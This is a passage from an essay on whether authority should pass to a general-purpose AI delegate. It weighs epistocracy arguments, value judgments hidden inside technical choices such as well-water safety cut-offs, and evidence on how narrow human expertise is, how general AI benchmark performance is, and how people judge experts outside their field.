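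Even so, Estlund thinks democracy needs more than fairness to justify it, because tossing a coin would be just as fair. He compares it to a jury trial. A verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. He accepts that another procedure might be more accurate than democracy, but holds that democracy is the most accurate one that all qualified points of view could accept. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us", provided it is true, and he suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy from the start. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the test does not even rule out plural voting, in which everyone votes but some people have more votes than others.

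The American philosopher Jason Brennan probably gave the best epistocratic answer, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports that Brennan agreed expertise is not a sufficient reason to give someone power over others, but argued that incompetence is a sufficient reason to withhold it. Suppose a jury convicts a man after ignoring the evidence, or because its members dislike people like him. Enforcing the verdict would be wrong, and we can see why without proving that an expert deserved to decide the case. Voters also decide matters that can cost other people their liberty or property, so Brennan thought those people have a right to a competent electorate. This let him argue for excluding the worst voters without claiming that knowledge gives anyone authority over others.

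Brennan's argument supports an AI ruler only if the standard of competence keeps rising as machines improve. If competence means knowing the basic facts and reasoning about them honestly, many voters will pass, however good the machines become. But no human would pass if it means deciding nearly as well as the best available decision-maker and that decision-maker is a superhuman system. Standards do rise this way in medicine, where treatment that was acceptable in 1950 might now be negligent. Someone must also set the standard and judge who meets it, and reasonable people will disagree about that, as they do about who the experts are.

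Daniel Viehoff argues against epistocracy without relying on what qualified people would accept. In *Authority and Expertise*, he argues that an expert's authority could be justified only as a remedy for the subject's own unreliability. The remedy fails if a policy of obeying the expert exposes the subject to problems much like those it was meant to solve. For example, a voter who is bad at judging economic policy may be just as bad at judging which economist to obey. A long public record of forecasts would make it easier to choose an expert, but only on questions about means.

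### Could a delegate be an expert on ends?

Estlund grants that some people know better than others what ought to be done. The German sociologist Max Weber denied that science could provide such knowledge. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917, he said that a scientist can tell people facing a practical choice which means would achieve their end, what side effects to expect, and whether the end fits with their other commitments. But she cannot show them that the end is worth the sacrifices it requires. Doctors, for instance, may know how to keep a dying patient alive, but medical science does not establish whether they should.

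This limit would apply equally to a delegate that had mastered every science, because it does not come from the narrowness of a scientist's training. Weber went further and held that no reasoning could settle a conflict between ultimate values, and that each person has to choose. Many moral philosophers reject this view.

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Moral Experts* (1972) that some people are better than others at working out what is right. Moral philosophers have practice in spotting bad arguments and are familiar with moral concepts. They also have time to gather the facts and think them through, which most people with other jobs do not. Singer thought it would be surprising if all this did not lead them to sound conclusions more often. An AI system could have all these advantages to a much greater degree.

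The evidence on human philosophers is discouraging. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley, and varied the order of the cases. The order shouldn't matter, but it affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as the other participants'. Quick answers to puzzles are a poor test of long reflection, but philosophical training might have improved consistency.

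Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would predict the results of policies better than people do, and that it would also answer ethical questions more accurately, to the extent that those questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. In his later book *Superintelligence*, he drew a general rule from this, which EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* states as the heuristic that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true.

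People could do this and still use their own values as the standard. Bostrom suggested asking the system to estimate how we would judge an outcome if we had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think about it. The system would then be working out what our values imply. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has questioned whether human values are coherent enough for this. For example, people want something to strive for, but they also want to get what they are striving for.

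The principle is about what to believe, and Estlund's objection is to the step from believing the adviser to obeying it. A parliament could accept that the system was probably right about fertiliser and still insist on voting. Rost gives the real example of *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores an offender's risk of committing another crime, but did not let the score determine the sentence. Rost notes that this works while judges can still form an independent judgment, and doubts that it would last if the adviser were far more capable than they were. A parliament that was wrong nearly every time it overruled its adviser would struggle to explain why it still voted.

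Some philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring on moral questions even to a reliable source. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a trustworthy friend and believes the friend's answer that it is. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain it to anyone or work out what follows about leather or eggs. When she turns down a steak, she is not responding to the reasons that make eating it wrong, so Hills thinks her action lacks a kind of moral worth.

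Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asks why it seems odd to defer to someone on a moral question when it seems normal to take a friend's word about the way to the station. If there are moral facts, and some people know more of them, taking their word should seem equally sensible. One possible explanation is that there are no moral facts, which would also undermine Bostrom's argument. Another is that people cannot identify a moral expert from a track record, because they can check the advice only against moral opinions they already hold.

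Hills's objection is more convincing for private conduct than for government. An infant who drinks clean water is no worse off if the official who set the limit deferred to a machine, and most people would rather have a good limit than an official with good moral understanding. The objection does strengthen Lackey's worry about deference, since citizens without moral understanding would be slow to notice bad moral advice. McGrath's problem of identification applies to governments as much as to individuals. Surveys can measure how highly people rate moral advice from AI, but a high rating is not evidence that the advice is right.

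People therefore have good reasons to keep the choice of ends. Raz's independence condition would protect a few personal choices, and the arguments from consent, domination and identification extend the protection to public policy. Whether people can keep the choice of ends depends on how cleanly they can separate it from the choice of means.

### A safe limit for water

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can do scientific work without making value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts or rejects one has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. She should demand much stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

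Suppose a government asks its AI system to close any unsafe well, and leaves it no other decision. The system tests 1,000 wells and estimates that the chance of being unsafe is 0.5% for each of 700 wells, 2% for each of 200 and 10% for each of 100. The estimates are as good as the evidence allows, but the system still has to decide how likely danger must be before it closes a well. If leaving an unsafe well open is 20 times as bad as closing a well, it should close every well with a chance above 5%. If it is 100 times as bad, the cut-off falls to 1%. The table gives the expected results.

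| Harm from leaving an unsafe well open, compared with closing a well | Wells closed | Safe wells closed | Unsafe wells left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times as bad | 100 | 90 | 7.5 |
| 100 times as bad | 300 | 286 | 3.5 |

The stricter rule closes 196 more safe wells to catch four more unsafe ones. Villages that lose their wells and parents of small children may disagree about whether that is worth it, and measuring nitrate will not resolve their disagreement. The system has to take a position on that question to carry out the instruction to close unsafe wells, even though the instruction looked purely technical.

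The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This advice suits the water system well, since it could hand over its 1,000 estimates and let ministers choose the cut-off. Rudner had foreseen the reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. This matters in practice because many smaller judgments go into an estimate. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), described pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours will miss fewer real dangers but raise more false alarms about the chemical.

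Nitrate raises a similar problem. The World Health Organization's guideline value is 50 milligrams per litre, which protects bottle-fed babies from a blood disorder. In 2018 Jörg Schullehner and colleagues reported that, among 2.7 million Danish adults, bowel cancer was more common in those whose water contained more than about 4 milligrams per litre. A study of this kind cannot rule out that some other difference between the groups was the cause. Before a delegate can estimate how many wells are unsafe, it has to decide whether to count a harm that researchers have not firmly established. It must also decide how long to wait for better studies while people go on drinking the water.

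Ministers can take back any of these choices once they know about it. They could set the cut-off themselves and tell the system which harms to count. But there are many such choices, and most look like technical details. A human engineer makes them too, though mainly about water, and other engineers can recognise what she has done. A general-purpose delegate would also make them about crops, housing and taxes, often in calculations that no official had time to read. Ministers could ask it to list the value judgments behind each recommendation, but they would then rely on it to recognise which of its judgments were about values.

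## Measurements of how narrow human skill is and how general AI skill is

The argument from narrow competence depends on how narrow human skill is and how general AI skill is. Researchers have measured the breadth of skill in people since 1901 and in AI systems mostly in the last few years.

### Training people at one task and testing them at another

Psychologists use the term "transfer of learning" for practice at one task improving performance at another. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested for it in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). They had a few people practise estimating the areas of rectangles of 10 to 100 square centimetres until they were much more accurate, and then had them estimate larger areas and other shapes. They improved only 30% to 52% as much on these as on the original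 rectangles. People who practised judging lines of about an inch got no better at judging lines of 6 to 12 inches. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice helps with a new task only to the extent that the two tasks share elements.

William Chase and Herbert Simon found a similar limit in people with years of practice. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), they showed a chess position to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. For positions from real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master did no better than the beginner, because he had learned to recognise groups of pieces that often occur together and the random boards lacked such groups. Only three people took part. Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled later studies in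 1996 and found that stronger players keep a small advantage on random boards.

How much training in one task improves performance in another depends on how similar the tasks are. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, distinguish near transfer, such as studying algebra to get better at geometry, from far transfer, such as studying algebra to get better at Chinese. They summarise an analysis that combined 14 meta-analyses of training in memory exercises, video games, music, chess or games that involve physical exercise, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. On tests of far transfer, trained people scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than untrained people, which would move an average person to about the 55th percentile.

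Even this small advantage probably came from how researchers ran and published the studies. People who take a training course may do better just because they expect to, so the best studies give the comparison group some other activity. Journals also prefer to publish positive results. The average effect fell to 0.00 once the analysis included only studies with an active comparison group and corrected for the missing negative results. Near transfer still appeared after similar checks. The evidence on chess is the most limited, since only three samples had an active comparison group.

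Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found that the better designed a study was, the less chess or music lessons seemed to help children with other subjects. People may expect chess and music to train the mind because chess masters and professional musicians are more intelligent than average, but clever children may simply be more likely to take up chess and keep playing.

Some reviews are less negative. *Training Willpower* covers 16 meta-analyses of training for mental skills such as working memory. Ten of them found near transfer and four found far transfer. However, it classifies some fairly short steps as far transfer, such as from a memory exercise to a test of self-control. Gobet and Sala also point out that a few positive results will occur by chance even if the true effect is zero.

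These training programmes are short, and no experiment has randomly assigned people to twenty years of training in cardiology. The evidence still makes it unlikely that a cardiologist's training improves her judgment about pensions. If she is also good at pensions policy, she probably learned it separately.

### Forecasters outside their specialty

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They estimated the chances of events such as a change of government or a recession, both in the countries they specialised in and in others. The experts were hardly more accurate within their specialty than outside it. They did better than students who had read a short briefing, but worse than simple statistical rules.

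The experts had little skill at forecasting even in their own field, so the small drop when they left it is only weak evidence against narrow competence. Political forecasters often wait years to find out whether they were right, and can usually explain away a mistake, so they have few chances to learn from experience. A surgeon finds out much sooner. Tetlock's result also covers only forecasting, which is one part of expertise. A historian of Russia might predict a Brazilian election about as well as a specialist on Brazil, but she couldn't read Brazilian archives in Portuguese.

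Later research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues is better evidence of broad competence. In forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011, they picked out the top 2% of volunteers each year and called them superforecasters. The superforecasters stayed unusually accurate the following year, on new questions about many countries and subjects. Most had no professional background in the subjects they forecast. Their skill covered many subjects but only one kind of task, estimating probabilities from public information.

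### General ability and the time it takes to learn

People can learn a second domain even if the first gives them no head start. The main obstacle is the time it takes, which may be growing. The economist Benjamin Jones argued that each generation inherits more knowledge than the last and has to spend longer learning before it can add anything, which he called the burden of knowledge. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he used American patent records to show that the age at which inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The number of inventors per patent rose by about 17% per decade, and inventors became less likely to switch technical fields. In a separate study of Nobel laureates and great inventors, he estimated that they began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than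 at its start.

The burden of knowledge explains all the trends together, because people who need longer to learn a field will start work later, choose a smaller part of it and rely more on colleagues for the rest. Longer schooling might have other causes, such as employers asking for more degrees.

Research on general mental ability is evidence against the view that human skill is narrow. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single underlying factor, *g*, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one such factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences between people across a set of tests. Scores on general tests also predict how well people do in a wide range of jobs, from clerical work to management.

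Estimates of how well tests of general mental ability predict job performance have fallen. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51. Employers mostly hire people with higher scores, so researchers rarely see how low scorers would have performed, and have to correct for this. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had corrected too much, and revised the figure to 0.31. A later analysis by Sackett's group, using only studies from this century, gave 0.22. The share of the differences in performance that the tests account for is the square of the correlation, so it has fallen from 26% to about 5%.

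Even the highest estimate would not show that people are competent in many domains at once, because the workers in these studies had mostly been trained for the jobs they were doing. A very able accountant would probably make a better nurse than a less able accountant would, but both would first need several years of training.

A hypothetical example shows how little general ability helps. Suppose it takes ten years to become a specialist in any domain, and a career lasts forty years. An ordinary learner could master four domains, and someone who learned 50% faster could master six, if neither forgot anything or spent any time working. Keeping a country's drinking water safe involves at least six domains, including medicine, chemistry, geology, farming, housing and tax. Human skill therefore seems to be narrow mainly because learning takes so long. Skill in one domain also does little to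 shorten the time needed to learn the next.

This explanation gives no reason to expect AI systems to be narrow. A developer can train one model on thousands of subjects together and then run as many copies as it has computers for, each with everything the model learned. Training still takes money and electricity, but the developer only has to train the model once, whereas every new doctor has to go to medical school.

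### One factor behind AI test scores

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to AI systems, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of problems, as a test. They calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates across models, then find the single weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

The share of variance that the best single combination of benchmarks captures depends on their correlations. If *k* benchmarks all correlated with one another at the same level *r*, the share would be (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.4, that is 45%, which is within the usual human range. With a correlation of 0.79, it would be 81%.

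*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found something close to the second case in scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The 12 benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding and professional tasks, among other things, and the average correlation between them was 0.79. The best single combination of the scores captured 79% of the variation among 96 configurations (a configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as how long it reasons). Zhu also used factor analysis, a related method that sets aside variation peculiar to one benchmark. Of the three factors extracted, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

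Other recent figures are similar. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one factor that explains almost 70% of the variation in its data. In creative work, *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variation among 83 models across six domains, and 76.8% after the researchers removed differences in abstract reasoning. The number of factors found depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. Zhu kept one, but cites another group that found eight among 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

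### What a single factor leaves open

A dominant factor means that a model that beats others at one task usually beats them at the rest, but even the best model may be bad at some tasks. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% in mathematics, and 6%, 8% and 10% in law. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation, yet none of the models could do a lawyer's job.

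The factor may also come from the choice of models. If psychologists gave the same tests to children aged 5 to 15, the older ones would do better at reading, arithmetic and drawing, and the dominant factor would mostly be age. Newer AI models have a similar advantage over older ones because they are usually trained with more computing power, more data and better methods. Kearns (2026) concluded in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies appears to be a stand-in for model size.

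When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, which suggests that this factor reflects more than the steady improvement of AI. But the sample was too small to measure the fall well, and the 95% interval ran from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33. Krakauer found signs that models began to specialise after developers started training them to reason at length. On four benchmarks, the leading component captured 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released after September 2024. The second group is so small that this is very weak evidence.

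Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to describe a model. He hid its score on one of four benchmarks of professional work and predicted that score from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors did better only with some prediction methods, including the most accurate one. The unevenness that the average misses is probably real, but the average is a good guide to how a model ranks on most tasks.

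The argument about power depends little on whether models improve together because they share an underlying ability or because developers keep making them larger. A finance ministry facing a system that forecasts tax receipts better than its own staff needs to know how well the system does compared with people, and learning that the system's size explains its advantage would not help.

### Tests against professionals

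*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), produced for OpenAI, is the broadest comparison of this kind. It covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other experts compared the AI system's answer with a human professional's without knowing which was which. At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47% of comparisons, CoinGeek reported. OpenAI announced scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

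These figures somewhat overstate the models' performance because they count ties as successes. A model that tied 70% of comparisons and lost the rest would score 70% without ever beating the professional. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly are good evidence that AI skill is broad, but with only five tasks per occupation, they are weak evidence about any one job. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run the tasks on newer systems and ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026 with a rating of 1,890. Like a chess rating, this score ranks models only against one another.

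GDPval also leaves out much of what makes professional work difficult. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, critics at the research firm SemiAnalysis object that each task gives the model all the facts it needs, whereas professionals spend much of their time finding the facts. Human experts also agreed with each other on only 71% of the comparisons in one set of tasks, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

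SemiAnalysis's *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) is a much harder test that gives models long assignments in 11 domains, including chip design, biology, finance and law. In one finance task, a model has to search about 2,000 files to analyse a fund's $880 million purchase of a majority stake in a snack company. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work overall. Almost every model scored zero in both finance and law.

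The scores are low partly because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that the best models would usually fail. A model that scores zero on the law tasks could still be useful for legal work. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard also covers only 206 tasks, or about 19 per domain. Its ranking of models within each domain is more useful here because every model is given the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led in chip design, hardware design and trading, Gemini 4 Carbon in biology and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra in materials science and in research on improving AI systems. Safety filters stopped some models from attempting parts of the biology, cybersecurity and alignment work, so these rankings partly reflect what developers allow.

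No single model is therefore best at everything, but every leader is a general-purpose system. This fits the observation by Michaud and colleagues that the most competent systems in any domain are general ones. They add that developers who want a specialised model usually start from a general one and train it further on a single task. They did not survey systems domain by domain to establish this, and there are clear exceptions. The strongest chess programs cannot discuss anything else, and AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins without being able to write an email. Developers can build excellent narrow systems for some problems, but for most office work the narrow system would have to compete with a general one that is already better. (Whether they can make a general system narrow again is a separate matter.)

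### Where AI systems still lag

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports very uneven results for the company's flagship model of September 2026. The table compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
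| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| GeneBench Pro | Genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, since a score of 37% on very hard genetics problems might be better than most geneticists could do. The changes between the two models are easier to interpret. Scores more than doubled in scientific computing and office automation but hardly moved in medicine and genetics, so general progress does not raise every skill at the same rate.

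People and AI systems sometimes find different things difficult. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted a memory test in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes they have already ruled out. Eleven people who could see their previous moves scored about 0.98 out of 1 on versions that used pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.631 from pictures, but 0.989 when the researchers added a written description containing no new information. Several other models did far worse from pictures. A person who could solve the written puzzle would hardly ever fail the illustrated one, so a good score in one format is a less reliable predictor of the score in the other for an AI system than for a person.

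GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and weaknesses of this kind can disappear quickly. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out how to play unfamiliar games without instructions. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, and OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, measured Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions. A model's score can therefore depend heavily on the software used to run it.

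On this evidence, current systems are weakest at long finance and law assignments where they have to find the relevant facts themselves, some kinds of biological analysis, and office work with many steps. These tests barely cover physical work such as repairing a burst main. A finance ministry could still truthfully tell a water authority's AI system that it was not yet reliable enough to run a large tax reform alone, but the ministry would have to check again with each new model.

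## Experiments on whether people discount experts outside their field

An expert's narrow skill limits her power only if other people notice when she has left her field and then defer to her less. Hayek doubted that laypeople do this. Psychologists have tested the question by telling people what someone is good at and measuring how much they trust that person on something else.

### Sorting out who knows what

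Psychologists use the term "division of cognitive labour" for how knowledge is spread across people with different occupations. Children understand it early. In *Early Understanding of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2002), Lutz and Keil asked children aged three to five whether a doctor or a car mechanic would know more about various things. The three-year-olds could match each to their typical work. The older children also tended to expect the doctor to know more about living things in general, and the mechanic more about machines. After seven further studies, Keil and other colleagues reported in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2008) that even five-year-olds group knowledge roughly as a university divides it into departments, without knowing what the departments are.

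Sorting experts by the resemblance between fields can mislead. A doctor may know very little about plants, although medicine and botany are both about living things. Adults who sort experts the same way could easily assume that a chemist such as Linus Pauling knows which vitamins cure a cold.

Adults competing for a prize also consider the subject when deciding whom to copy. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, recruited 397 people online to answer 100 quiz questions on geography, art history, languages and estimating weights. Players worked in groups of about ten and could copy someone else's answer. In the second round, some players could see how often each player had been copied on either the same topic or a different one, and they overwhelmingly chose the same topic. But when the only alternative was a random ID number, players overwhelmingly preferred to see how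 often others had been copied on a different topic.

It was sensible to rely on a player's reputation in another topic. In an earlier experiment with the same quiz, scores on different topics correlated at between 0.24 and 0.6, so a player who was good at art history was more likely to do well at geography than a player about whom nothing was known. However, the choice also means that people use a reputation from another field when they have no better information. Voters often have no better information when a famous scientist talks about economic policy.

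### How much trust an expert loses

In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026) showed 498 American adults short biographies of fictional experts on six topics, including skincare, stock investments and abortion. They independently varied seven details, including whether the expert's degree was relevant to the topic. A relevant degree raised trust by 0.53 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average rating for an expert with a relevant degree would be higher than about 70% of the ratings for experts without one. Long research experience raised trust by about the same amount (0.54), recognition from other researchers by 0.41, and a degree from a famous university by only 0.11.

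People therefore cared much more about whether an expert's training fitted the topic than about how glamorous it was. There were exceptions, such as advice on stocks, where being a self-made multimillionaire raised trust as much as having a degree in finance rather than classics.

Smaller studies have been less consistent. *Authors’ academic but not personal expertise affects message credibility in science communication* (2026) reports three experiments on whether an author's expertise makes a text more credible. In the first, with 203 participants, readers found the same text more credible when its author had high expertise, but a replication with 182 participants did not find this effect. In the third, with 206 participants, academic expertise made the text more credible, but personal experience did not. The first two experiments compared authors with more and less expertise, so they are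 only indirect evidence about experts writing outside their field.

van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, tested reactions to trespassing experts more directly. They wrote 16 short news articles in which a scientist reported a finding and another expert of the same rank called it debatable. For one finding, for example, the critic was either an evolutionary ecologist, who worked in the relevant field, or a microbiologist, who did not. In the last of three experiments, 105 Australians rated the critic's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10 on average when the field matched and 3.4 when it didn't. This is a difference of 0.93 standard deviations. Asked whether the critic had the right expertise to comment, participants were correct on about 14 of the 16 articles.

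Participants who distrusted the critic still gave the criticism some weight. Average belief in the original finding was 6.8 out of 10 when the critic worked in another field and 6.4 when the critic worked in the relevant field. That gap was only about a fifth of the gap in trust. In the two earlier experiments, with 105 students and 110 people from 22 countries, the gaps in belief were 0.65 and 0.30 points. Every article included a critic, so the experiments cannot show how much an objection from outside the field lowered belief compared with no objection.

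In all three experiments, only participants who scored higher on tests of scientific knowledge or reasoning took the critic's field into account when judging the original scientist. Ballantyne and Dunning's *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* describes a survey in which people who knew little about scientific method tended to think that scientists can say whatever they like, and also distrusted scientists on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. If both patterns are general, the people who are worst at noticing when experts speak outside their field are also the least willing to listen to experts speaking within it.

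In *Social Science Expertise Need Credible Engagement to Reach the Public*, Plantec, Gibert and colleagues (2026) showed 1,080 adults in France the opening of a paywalled newspaper opinion piece and varied its author. Readers trusted academics more than practitioners such as chief executives, but most of this advantage disappeared when the academics wrote outside their own field. An economist writing about family life, for example, might be no more credible than a business leader writing about it. Partial replications in Britain and Spain showed the same pattern.

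### When a good opinion spreads

People's opinion of one of a person's traits also tends to affect how they judge the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. Thorndike's *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920) described it in army officers' ratings of the men under them. In the ratings made by three officers, physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too even to reflect the men's real qualities, although ratings alone cannot show how much of the correlation was illusory.

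In an experiment reported in *The Halo Effect* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that these judgments depended on how much they liked him. This is better evidence of a halo effect than Thorndike's, but it doesn't test whether skill in one field makes someone seem skilled in another.

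Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, studied how political agreement affects judgments of an unrelated skill. They asked Americans to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and to answer questions about politics. After each answer, participants saw the response of one of four computer programs presented as other players. Two of these players agreed with the participant on 80% of political questions, and the other two on 20%. Within each pair, one player sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other sorted 50% correctly, no better than guessing.

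Participants then sorted new shapes and chose which of two players to consult each time. They expected a bonus for doing well, so they had a reason to choose the more accurate player. Ninety-seven people did this stage in the first experiment and 101 in the second. The table shows how often they consulted each player and how they had rated its competence at sorting shapes, from 0 to 100. If they had no preference, they would have consulted each player 25% of the time.

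| Player | Share of choices, first experiment | Share of choices, second experiment | Rated competence, first experiment | Rated competence, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded, guessing | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Opposed, accurate | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Opposed, guessing | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

In both experiments, people rated a player who shared their politics but guessed at the shapes as better at the shape task than an accurate player who disagreed with them politically. They also consulted the like-minded guesser more often, although in the second experiment this difference could have been due to chance. The researchers call this an epistemic spillover, because an opinion formed in one domain affects whom people consult in another.

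The spillover limited how much consulting other players could improve participants' accuracy. Given the choices participants made in the first experiment, someone who always adopted the consulted player's answer would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% if they had chosen players at random and 75% if they had chosen an accurate player whenever possible. Political agreement explains only part of this shortfall, since participants also hardly distinguished between the two like-minded players.

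Three features of the experiments may have made the spillover larger than usual. Participants had to choose after seeing each player sort only 20 shapes, a short track record. The shapes followed no rule, so participants could not learn to judge the answers for themselves. The researchers also excluded people who couldn't identify which players were more similar to them (57 of 154 in the first experiment and 85 of 186 in the second), so those who remained had noticed the players' politics particularly well.

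Political agreement can also make up for a lack of relevant training. In another experiment by Güngör and colleagues, 1,776 adults read about a researcher who had written a best-selling book on abortion. The researcher had either a medical degree and a long research record, or a degree in mechanical engineering and a short record. When participants didn't know the researcher's views, they rated their trust in the doctor at 4.92 out of 7 and in the engineer at 3.98. An engineer who shared their views scored 5.05, and a doctor who held opposing views scored 4.01. Agreement accounted for about 20% of the variation in trust, and qualifications for about 8%. The bias was about equally strong among opponents of abortion and supporters of abortion rights.

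Participants even considered the researcher's academic background more relevant to abortion when they agreed with the researcher. They may have formed a general impression first, then adjusted their view of the qualifications to fit it. In a separate survey, 208 people had rated an expert's politics as fairly unimportant, so people may not realise how much an expert's politics affect their judgement. Güngör and colleagues chose abortion because most people already have firm opinions about it, and they note that qualifications might matter more than politics on less divisive subjects. Few people have a moral position on nitrate, for example, although a farmer facing a fertiliser levy might.

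### Do experts know where their knowledge ends?

If experts kept to what they knew, audiences would have less need to notice when they strayed outside their field. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance and how well they knew 15 financial terms, three of which were invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for their actual knowledge. Psychologists call this kind of false claim overclaiming.

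In one experiment, warning people that some terms were made up did not weaken the link between feeling knowledgeable and claiming to know those terms. The researchers also gave some people an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more knowledgeable, and those people then claimed more familiarity with places that do not exist. This suggests that feeling like an expert can lead people to claim knowledge they don't have.

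The participants were members of the public who considered themselves knowledgeable, so professionals might behave differently. They also overclaimed mostly about subjects they felt they knew. People who thought they knew a lot of biology, for example, were especially likely to claim to recognise invented biological terms. This gives little support to Ortega's picture of the specialist who claims authority on every subject. It suggests that experts are more likely to overreach on questions that sound like part of their own field.

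Audiences may find that kind of overreach the hardest to notice. Güngör and colleagues suggest that people who would reject medical advice from a mechanical engineer might consider a chemist "close enough". Their experiments, like many of the others, tested experts speaking far outside their fields, so the results may overstate how much trust an expert loses by moving to a neighbouring field. Ballantyne notes that journalists also encourage overreach by coaxing well-known academics into commenting on other subjects, and that academics may find the invitation very hard to refuse.

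### From fictional professors to public authorities

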